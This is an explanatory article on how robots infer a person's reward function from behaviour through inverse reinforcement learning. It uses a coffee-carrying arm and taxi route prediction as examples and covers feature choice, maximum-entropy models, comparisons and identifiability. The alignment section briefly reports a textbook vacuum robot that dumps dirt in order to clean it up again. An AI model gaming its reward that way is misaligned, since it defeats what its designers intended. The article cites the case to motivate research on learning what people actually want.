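# How robots infer a person's reward function from behaviour, and why the choice of features matters

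## Background: reward functions, features and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Robotics researchers suppose that a person could score every way of doing a task, with higher scores for the ways they prefer, and write programs that estimate the scoring rule, called a reward function, from the person's behaviour. A robot can then search for the behaviour with the highest estimated reward, including in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including route prediction for taxis and robot navigation among pedestrians. In the best-known early case, researchers recorded an expert helicopter operator, inferred how the operator traded off 24 features of the flight, and used the result to teach a remote-controlled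 helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

A humbler task will serve as the example here. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table for one particular person. A laptop stands on the table and someone sits beside it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate this scene with a seven-jointed arm and describe each moment of the arm's motion by four numbers:

- the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop;
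- the height of the hand above the table;
- the horizontal distance from the hand to the person;
- the uprightness of the cup, which is 1 when the cup stands straight and 0 when it lies on its side.

Numbers of this kind are called features, written φ. A feature is only a measurement and doesn't specify whether a higher value is better. Its exact definition still matters: distance to the laptop is measured horizontally, for example, so a hand directly above the keyboard is at distance zero at any height. The simulated table also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which are irrelevant to the task.

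### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

A state (s) describes the scene at one moment, such as the angles of the arm's joints, the tilt of the cup, and the positions of the laptop and the person. An action (a) is what the robot does next, such as sending a command to its joint motors. A trajectory (τ) is the sequence of states and actions in one whole run, from picking the cup up to setting it down. A policy (π) is a rule that picks an action in every state, including states that a given trajectory never reaches. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

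Add a reward function R and a discount factor γ, and the result is a Markov decision process, by far the most popular model of the observed person in this field, according to Arora and Doshi. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and action alone, and not on how the arm got there. The value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ is the total reward that it collects on average:

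V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. For a short task with a definite end, such as carrying a cup, one can set γ to 1 so that rewards at every step count equally.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function, R, and the robot looks for a policy with the highest value, often by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for an R that would explain it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. The entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, gives some of his motives: nobody can directly observe the reward functions of people and animals, and a machine apprentice might do well to learn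 what its teacher wants as a step towards learning the task.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms require the person's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what a robot gets when a person demonstrates a task from start to finish. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and they found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

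### Why infer a reward when the robot could copy

A more direct way to use a demonstration is to imitate it. Behaviour cloning trains a model to choose the action the person took in each recorded state. It needs no reward function and no search for an optimal policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as simple, effective and broadly applicable. Inverse reinforcement learning takes more computation, since most of its algorithms repeatedly adjust the reward and then find the best policy for it.

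Despite that drawback, inferring a reward can be worthwhile because the reward can still apply when conditions differ from those in which the robot learned it. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to drive across a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns rules such as "turn right at this intersection" and can fail at intersections the expert never visited. If the robot instead infers that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

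Suppose the laptop stood on the left of the coffee table in every demonstration, and the person always swung the cup to the right. If somebody then moves the laptop to the right, a program that has copied the swing will still swing right and carry the coffee over the keyboard. A robot that has inferred that more distance from the laptop is better will measure the distance to the laptop's new position, and its planner will swing left. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this change as a test case. The robot has to carry coffee past a laptop in a new position, and the person pushes the arm further away from it, because distance from the laptop matters to the person wherever the laptop stands. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. If a person pushes a robot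 closer to one table, a robot that learns a reward from the push will move closer to a second table as well.

Copying has two further weaknesses. First, small errors put the arm in positions slightly unlike any the person demonstrated, a problem known as covariate shift. The copied policy is less reliable there, so the next error is larger and the arm drifts further off. Second, a movement that suits a human arm may be clumsy or impossible for a robot with different joints, while the goal "keep the cup upright" applies to both.

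This argument is easy to overstate. A cloned policy may well learn to steer around the laptop if it takes the laptop's position as an input and has seen demonstrations with the laptop in many places. A reward also carries over only if its features do. If the designer had described the arm by its coordinates on the table, the robot might have inferred a preference for the right-hand side, which would be no more useful after the move than the copied swing. Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they write that a reward can transfer "in principle", but that demonstrations from a single environment only partly determine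 it.

Another reason to infer rewards from behaviour is that they are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a designer would have to state exactly how to trade off one goal against another. Most people can drive sensibly without being able to say how many metres of following distance are worth one lane change.

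Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, took up the idea of inferring rewards from behaviour because objectives written by hand tend to leave things out. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. They repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that many such cases have been recorded and that the results are typically harmless, if unintended. A designer might reward a coffee-carrying robot for speed and for keeping the cup upright, but forget to include keeping the cup away from a laptop. A person who steers around the laptop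 supplies that missing information without having to think of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot the fixed aim of maximising the person's reward, which the person knows and the robot has to learn. This keeps the robot from adopting the person's desires as its own. People's behaviour in the morning suggests that they want coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, nobody wants a robot that wants coffee.

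### The reward as a weighted sum of features

A reward function could in theory assign an unrelated number to every state, and no amount of demonstrating would then be enough to learn it. Researchers usually assume something much simpler, that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + w₄φ₄(s) = w·φ(s)

The weights w say how much each feature counts for this person. A positive weight means that more of the feature is better, a negative weight that less is better, and a weight of zero that the person does not care. For a whole trajectory, Merker and colleagues add each feature up over all the states, which gives a list of totals φ(τ), and the reward is

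R(τ) = w·φ(τ)

They also cap the length of w at 1, which stops the numbers from growing without limit.

Suppose the robot can carry the cup along one of two paths. The distances here are invented, and each path has only three moments to keep the sums short. Path A stays well clear of the laptop but passes close to the person. Its distances from the laptop are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 metres, a total of 1.8. Path B stays away from the person but passes close to the laptop, at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 metres, a total of 0.6. It also runs lower and tilts the cup slightly. Ana has her thesis stored on the laptop, while Ben has an old laptop and dislikes having a machine near his face. Both want the cup upright and fairly low.

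| Feature | Path A, total | Path B, total | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Height above table | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Distance from person | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Uprightness of cup | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For Ana the rewards are:

- Path A: 1.44 − 0.14 + 0.20 + 1.50 = 3.00
- Path B: 0.48 − 0.06 + 0.44 + 1.40 = 2.26

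For Ben they are:

- Path A: 0.36 − 0.14 + 0.80 + 1.50 = 2.52
- Path B: 0.12 − 0.06 + 1.76 + 1.40 = 3.22

Ana prefers path A and Ben prefers path B, although the robot measured the same things for both. Uprightness makes the largest contribution to three of the four totals, but it hardly affects either choice because the two paths are almost equally upright. Path A is 1.2 ahead on distance from the laptop and 1.2 behind on distance from the person. Height and uprightness together add only 0.02 in favour of path A, so the choice depends on which of the two distances has the larger weight.

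Because reward is summed over moments, a positive weight on distance from the laptop gives a slower trajectory more reward just for lasting longer. Rewards can therefore be compared fairly only between trajectories with the same number of moments. In the simulations of Merker and colleagues, every trajectory has 21 waypoints.

The same sum works for policies. A policy may produce different trajectories on different runs, so one takes the average discounted total of each feature, which researchers call the policy's feature expectations and write μ(π). Because the weights stay the same from moment to moment, they come outside the average, and the value of the policy is simply

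V^π = w·μ(π)

If a person's reward really has this form, four averages determine how good a way of carrying coffee is for that person. Two policies with the same four averages are therefore equally good, however different they look.

Some researchers use more than a weighted sum of features. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) study how people customise a small household robot. They fit both linear models and neural networks to the features. Losey and colleagues keep the weighted sum but subtract a penalty for the effort a person puts into pushing the robot, because they think the robot should not rely on being pushed.

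In every version, the features determine what can matter, and the weights determine how much it matters to one person. Designers typically fix the features before the robot starts learning from its user, whether they write them by hand, learn them from data or get them from a language model. The robot has to learn the weights from the user because, as Losey and colleagues observe, objectives differ between people and can change from task to task and even from day to day. With the features fixed, the robot only has to find a few numbers, four in the coffee example.

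That convenience makes the choice of features very important, and Dennler and colleagues hold that how designers define them heavily influences how effectively a robot can adapt to a specific user. A third person at the table might care about neither the laptop nor elbow room but hate the noise of the motors. None of the four features measures noise, so no setting of the four weights will make the robot quieter except by accident.

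## How the weights are inferred from behaviour

Once a designer has fixed the features, the robot only has to find the weights w. One approach is to look for a policy whose feature expectations match the person's, which can produce good behaviour even without identifying w. A later approach treats behaviour as a noisy choice and looks for weights that would make that choice likely. This lets the robot learn from comparisons and corrections as well as demonstrations.

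### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng's method uses the fact that a policy's value is w·μ(π), the weighted sum of its feature expectations. The robot can estimate the person's feature expectations, μ_E, without knowing w, by adding up the discounted features in each demonstration and averaging the totals.

Now suppose the robot finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of μ_E. The gap in value between the robot's behaviour and the person's is then

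|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a vector. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w is at most 1. The argument works for any such w, so the robot can match the person's performance without learning what the person wants.

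In the coffee example, suppose the person's average totals are 1.8 for distance from the laptop, 0.7 for height, 1.0 for distance from the person and 3.0 for uprightness. The robot's are 1.7, 0.7, 1.1 and 3.0, so the two lists are 0.14 apart. The robot does 0.06 worse than the demonstrations under Ana's weights and 0.06 better under Ben's. No weights within the cap could make the difference larger than 0.14.

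To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng use the following loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the person outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations and add them to the collection.
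6. Return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step because it estimates a reward under which the person's behaviour is better than the alternatives. If each policy is treated as a point in space, the new weights give the direction from the robot's policies towards the person's. In a simpler version of the algorithm, the weights are μ_E minus the nearest feature expectations that the loop has reached so far. If the person keeps the cup further from the laptop than the robot does, the weight on that distance is positive in the next round.

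Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds. They also bound the number of demonstrations it needs, and this bound grows with the number of features. When the loop ends, at least one policy in the collection does as well as the person to within ε, but which one depends on the unknown w. A designer can inspect the candidates and choose one, or the robot can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average features match the person's.

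If a person always steers the coffee midway between the laptop and a colleague, random mixing could produce a robot that passes close to the laptop on Monday and close to the colleague on Tuesday. The averages would match, and the two ways of behaving would score the same under a weighted sum of features, but few people would consider them equally good. The guarantee also applies only to the setting of the demonstrations. If someone rearranges the table, the robot needs weights that still work there, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true ones.

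They tested the method on a simulated motorway. The car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes means leaving the road. Fifteen features record which of five positions the car is in (three lanes and the ground on either side) and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each. The table gives the feature expectations for collisions and the weight the algorithm put on collisions.

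| Driving style | Collisions, demonstration | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

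The last two drivers hit cars equally often. For the driver who aimed at other cars, collisions have the largest weight among the features that Abbeel and Ng report. For the driver who stayed in the middle lane, the weight on collisions is close to zero and the weight on the middle lane is 0.81. So the weights distinguished a driver who wanted to crash from one who didn't care, even though the theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

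The evidence is otherwise fairly weak. There was no true reward to score the policies against, and Abbeel and Ng chose each final policy by inspection and judged by eye how closely it resembled the demonstration. Some of the matches were also loose. For example, the nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% under the learned policy.

### Behaviour as a noisy choice

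Many ways of behaving can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, imagine a driver whose trips over a month include 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges. A model could match those totals by driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges on one trip, then avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others. Imperfect demonstrations add to the ambiguity, because matching them may require a mixture of policies, and many mixtures would match.

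*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a principle from statistical physics to choose, from all the distributions with the right average features, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the possible trajectories. Any other distribution would favour some trajectories without a basis in the features. The month of sensible trips with one absurd one has very low entropy, so this rule excludes it.

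The formula follows from a standard piece of calculus. To maximise entropy while holding the average of each feature fixed, one attaches a multiplier to each feature and sets the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero. The result is that log P(τ) equals a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with the multipliers as the weights. Taking exponentials gives

P(τ) = exp(β w·φ(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(β w·φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely.

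The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on those with the highest reward. Path A was worth 3.00 to Ana and path B 2.26. If those were her only options, she would choose A with probability 0.68 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 5. Ziebart and colleagues have no separate β in their formula, so the length of w also sets how consistent the person's choices are. If the length of w is capped, the model needs β to represent that consistency.

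Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula by assuming that a person settles for good enough and on average falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount. Of the distributions that fit this assumption, the noisily rational one has the highest entropy, and a larger shortfall gives a smaller β. This is a reason to use the model when one knows nothing else about a person's mistakes, though real people also err in systematic ways.

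To learn the weights, the robot looks for the w that makes the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-probability, averaged over the demonstrations, has a simple form:

slope = β × (average features observed − average features expected under the current w)

If the cup's distance from the laptop, summed over each demonstration, averages 1.8 and the current weights predict 1.2, the robot raises the weight on that distance. If the model predicts a more upright cup than the person holds, the robot lowers the weight on uprightness. It repeats these adjustments until the predictions match the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues show that when actions have certain outcomes, the problem is convex, so small uphill steps cannot get stuck at a local maximum that falls short of the best solution. At the maximum, the observed and expected features match, so the guarantee of Abbeel and Ng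 carries over. The robot now has a single distribution over trajectories instead of a collection of policies to choose from.

The expected features are the hardest part to compute, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. On a road map or a grid, Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them all. They work backwards from the destination to sum the exponentiated rewards of all routes onward from each place, which gives the probability of each turn. They then work forwards from the start to find the expected number of visits to each place under the model. For robot arms with continuous joint angles, researchers usually have to approximate Z, for example by sampling trajectories.

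### Predicting taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tried the model on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. They put GPS loggers in the cabs and collected more than 100,000 miles of driving over about three months, on a map with over 300,000 road segments. For each route, they counted the miles on each type of road, in each speed band and with each number of lanes, and the turns of each kind, from hard left to hard right. These counts were the 22 features in the maximum-entropy paper. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, the day of the week, and reports of accidents, congestion and closures.

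In the maximum-entropy paper, Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Given a trip's start and destination, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The maximum-entropy model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route model.

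A closer alternative applied the noisy choice to each turn separately instead of to whole routes. Ramachandran and Amir had used a model of that kind in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Such a model can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. Suppose three equally good roads lead from one town to another, and two of them begin with the same turn. A model of single turns can give the road with its own first turn a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while a model of whole routes gives each a third. The difference in accuracy on the taxi data was small. The single-turn model's routes shared 77.3% of the distance with the actual routes.

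*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used 80% of the trips for training and tested three kinds of prediction. The table gives the scores for two of them. The Markov models in the table estimate a driver's next turn from drivers' past turns at the same intersection.

| Model | Next turn correct | Route distance shared | Routes at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Markov model | 86.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
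| Fastest route | – | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Maximum entropy with road features | 93.2% | 82.6% | 61.0% |

Without the time and traffic features, the model predicted 91.0% of turns correctly. The third task was to predict a destination partway through a trip. The model did better than its best competitor early in the trip, and about as well when given most of the route.

The features explain much of the gap between the road-feature model and the Markov models. A Markov model, like a cloned policy, has no basis for a prediction at an intersection where it has no data, whereas the road-feature model can compute the cost of any road from its speed limit, lanes and type. Ziebart and colleagues say this lets the model generalise to places a driver has never visited.

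*Navigate Like a Cabbie* did not score unfamiliar roads separately, so its evidence that the learned weights carry over to them is indirect, but it is fairly strong. When a Markov model was given more exact information about the destination, its accuracy on turns fell from 85.8% to 59.3%, because it had hardly any past trips to each exact place. Even the fastest-route rule, which learns nothing from the drivers, predicted whole routes better than the Markov models did. However, the paper also gave every road segment a feature of its own, to capture whatever the general features missed. These extra features can improve predictions on familiar roads, but they don't help on a road without data.

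The study is less informative about adapting to one person, because Ziebart and colleagues pooled all 25 drivers and learned a single set of weights. Their survey suggests that pooling hides differences in preference. When they offered 21 students seven routes for a familiar trip, no route was the favourite of more than eight.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) later applied the method on a much larger scale, to a road network with 200 million states and features such as predicted travel time, surface condition and road type. The learned rewards improved route accuracy by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. In a smaller set of cities, the maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods each predicted 45.2% of driving routes exactly when the reward was a weighted sum of the features. Both reached about 50% with a more flexible reward that included a neural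 network. For these two methods, the form of the reward function mattered much more than the inference algorithm.

### Comparisons and corrections

A demonstration is demanding to give, especially with a robot arm that has seven joints. People can also point out which of two motions they prefer, or push the arm when it goes wrong. Jeon and colleagues argue that all of these are choices from a set of options, and that one formula covers them:

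P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

To use it, the designer has to specify what the options were and which robot trajectory each of them stands for.

| Behaviour | Options | Trajectory that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |
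| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | The motion so far followed by standing still, or the full plan |

A correction takes the most work to interpret because Ana pushes the arm ten centimetres away from the laptop at one moment, but a reward applies to a whole trajectory. The robot therefore keeps the start and end of its plan and bends the rest to pass through the point she pushed the arm to. It then compares the reward of that trajectory with those of the trajectories other pushes would have produced.

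The options a person chooses from determine what a robot can learn from the choice. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal without crossing a rug. If two trajectories both end at the goal, a preference between them may show that the person wants to avoid the rug, but it gives no information about how much the goal matters. A demonstration does give that information, because the person could have stopped short of the goal but continued to it.

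With demonstrations and corrections, however, the robot isn't given the options the person chose from and has to assume them, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge is risky. If Ana can reach the robot's arm from only one side, but the robot assumes she could have pushed it in any direction, it will mistake the limits of her reach for a preference.

For a comparison between trajectories A and B, the formula has just two terms in the denominator:

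P(A over B) = exp(β w·φ(A)) / [ exp(β w·φ(A)) + exp(β w·φ(B)) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by the first term gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·[φ(A) − φ(B)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. In its original form, each player has a strength, and the chance that one player beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Here trajectories take the place of players, and the strength of a trajectory τ is exp(β w·φ(τ)). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it has since been used in wine tasting, university rankings and the development of large language models.

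Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty ways to derive the Bradley–Terry model. One of the simplest is to require that odds multiply. If Ana prefers trajectory A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at odds of 3 to 1, she must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Only the Bradley–Terry model satisfies this rule for every set of three trajectories. The rule is convenient because it lets the robot place all trajectories on a single scale and compare pairs it has never asked about.

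### Updating a belief about the weights

A single best guess at w doesn't show how sure the robot should be. Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping a probability for every possible reward function instead, and revising these probabilities with Bayes' rule as evidence comes in:

P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w)

The middle term is the probability of the choice if w were correct, which we get from the noisily rational model. The last term is the belief before the choice. The ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1.

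In a simple example, a robot uses just two features, distance from the laptop and distance from the person. It considers two hypotheses about its user, who cares either only about distance from the laptop, w = (1, 0), or only about distance from the person, w = (0, 1). The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each and assumes β = 5. It shows the user two trajectories, A and B. A scores 0.6 higher than B on distance from the laptop and 0.6 lower on distance from the person, so φ(A) − φ(B) = (0.6, −0.6). The user picks A.

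- If w = (1, 0), A is better by 0.6. The probability of picking A is 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) = 0.953.
- If w = (0, 1), A is worse by 0.6. The probability of picking A is 1 / (1 + e^(3)) = 0.047.

Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.4765 and 0.0235, which add up to 0.5. After rescaling, the belief that only the laptop matters is 0.4765 / 0.5 = 0.953.

One answer has moved the robot from even odds to about 20 to 1. A second identical answer would raise the belief to 0.998, and a contradictory one would return it to 0.5. The belief changes this quickly largely because of the assumed β. With β = 1, the first answer would have raised it only to 0.646. The change also depends on the pair of trajectories. If A had been better by 0.6 on both features, both hypotheses would have predicted the user's answer equally well, and the belief would not have changed.

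Some researchers assume β is infinite, so each answer rules out every w that disagrees with it. This makes the computation easier, but a single mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the correct weights. In the example, two contradictory answers would eliminate every hypothesis.

The same procedure works with many more hypotheses. In a case study, Jeon and colleagues applied it to a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distances from the table and from a person. They spread 1,371 candidate weight vectors evenly over the possibilities and used the strict version of the rule. A designer first chose weights that worked in two training scenes. Many other candidates produced the same behaviour in those scenes but went wrong in two new ones. One improved trajectory and one comparison then ruled out enough candidates that all the rest gave the right trajectory in all four scenes.

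The robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, provided each choice depends only on w and the options available at the time. If some kinds of behaviour are more reliable than others, each kind gets its own β. In gridworlds with three features and simulated users who never made mistakes, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations taught the robot most at the beginning and that comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

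*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) also uses demonstrations to set the initial belief and then comparisons to refine it. In three simulated tasks, starting from one demonstration significantly sped up learning. People who tried both the combined method and demonstrations alone rated the robot trained with the combined method as better at its task, but Bıyık found no evidence that they thought this method was easier to use.

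## What behaviour cannot reveal about the reward

The robot in the last example learned quickly because it had only two hypotheses, the two trajectories clearly distinguished them, and it knew how reliable its user was. Behaviour is often less informative, even when the person has a reward function and the robot measures the right features. Many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Two features can rise and fall together, so the robot cannot tell which one the person cares about. The robot can also take a mistake for a preference unless it knows what mistakes the person tends to make.

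### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a person behaves optimally. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of reaching each next state when they take the action they favour, let P_a be the same table for another action a, and let R list one reward per state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell proved that the person's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a and in every state,

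(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition in a few lines. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of values V^π, one for each starting state. So the person's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The reward of the present state cancels because the person collects it whichever action they take.

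If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour. Nontrivial rewards are nearly as hard to exclude. Suppose the arm can carry the cup either past the laptop or round the far side, and the task then ends. If Ana takes the far side, we can infer only that it is worth at least as much to her as the route past the laptop. Rewards of 1 for the far side and 0 for the laptop route satisfy this, and so do rewards of 100 and 99. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal under some reward function, so a good fit is weak evidence that a reward is the right one.

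Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit the behaviour by adding preferences of their own, which are sensible rules of thumb but not evidence about the person. As The Gradient explains, they looked for the reward that makes the person's action beat the next best by the widest margin, with a penalty that keeps rewards small and sets most of them to zero.

The noisily rational model rules out the all-zero reward, because someone with nothing to gain would pick every action equally often. But it can't determine the reward's scale, because doubling w and halving β leaves its predictions unchanged. This matters little for planning, since doubling every reward doesn't change which trajectory is best.

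Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change a reward without changing behaviour. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add a bonus to each step from s to the next state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take γ = 1 and let Φ be the distance from the laptop, so that the arm earns a bonus for moving away and pays a penalty for moving closer. Suppose it starts 0.5 metres from the laptop and finishes 0.6 metres away. If it swings out to 0.7 metres on the way, the bonuses are +0.2 and −0.1. If it passes within 0.1 metres, they are −0.4 and +0.5. Both add up to 0.1, because everything between the start and the finish cancels. A person who enjoys each movement away from the laptop, and dislikes each movement towards it equally, will therefore carry the cup exactly like someone who doesn't care about the laptop. (The feature in the coffee example is different,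 because it adds up the distances themselves, and those totals do depend on the path.)

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that, apart from rescaling, potential shaping is the only change to a reward function that leaves the optimal policy the same whatever the transition probabilities are. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) finds that it is still the only addition to the reward guaranteed to do this when certain facts about the transitions are known.

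### When the environment changes

For a single environment, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown. They assume that the person is noisily rational about each action, taking its future consequences into account, and that the observer knows the policy perfectly. One can then choose any function v of the state and find a reward that fits:

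R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

A person's policy does not fully determine their reward function. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves ten numbers the policy doesn't fix, one for each state.

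This ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays the same and the robot's model of the person is correct, because any reward that fits the behaviour will then rank every policy as the person would. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by rescaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that noisily rational behaviour leaves no other differences undetermined.

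A reward that fits a person's behaviour can make wrong predictions when the environment changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of setting v to zero, so that the reward of an action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Suppose a taxi driver usually turns right because the motorway lies that way. The logarithmic reward fits perfectly, but it rewards the turn itself, so it only restates the driver's policy as a reward function. If the motorway closes, the driver will start turning left, while a noisily rational planner with this reward will go on turning right as often as before.

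One remedy is to observe behaviour driven by the same reward in a second environment. A driver chooses a road both for itself and for where it leads, and a closure further on changes only the second. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors determines the reward up to an added constant, provided the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they don't differ enough if shaping the reward with a different potential in each environment can give identical results. The two policies then cannot be used to determine which reward is correct. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two experts who share a reward but face different transitions.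 Rawat and Rust cite later work that also identifies the discount factor, using experts with different planning horizons.

A deadline can also help identify the reward. On the last step of a task the future no longer matters, so comparing late choices with early ones separates immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this comparison determines the reward up to a constant if the reward at the end is known, the other rewards don't change over time, and the available actions are varied enough. However, the method requires many complete runs of the task.

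All these results assume exact knowledge of the policy. A policy estimated from a finite number of demonstrations will contain errors, and Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are too alike, small errors in the policy can become large errors in the reward. If a robot has to adapt to one person, the behaviour it observes in both environments must also reflect that person's preferences, so it can't combine Ana's behaviour at one table with Ben's at another.

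Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features removes much of this ambiguity, because a shaped version of Ana's reward will not usually be a weighted sum of the same four features. Rawat and Rust describe such assumptions as common in economics. They also warn about a stronger assumption, that the reward of one action in each state is already known. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while its rewards, and possibly its predictions in other settings, are wrong.

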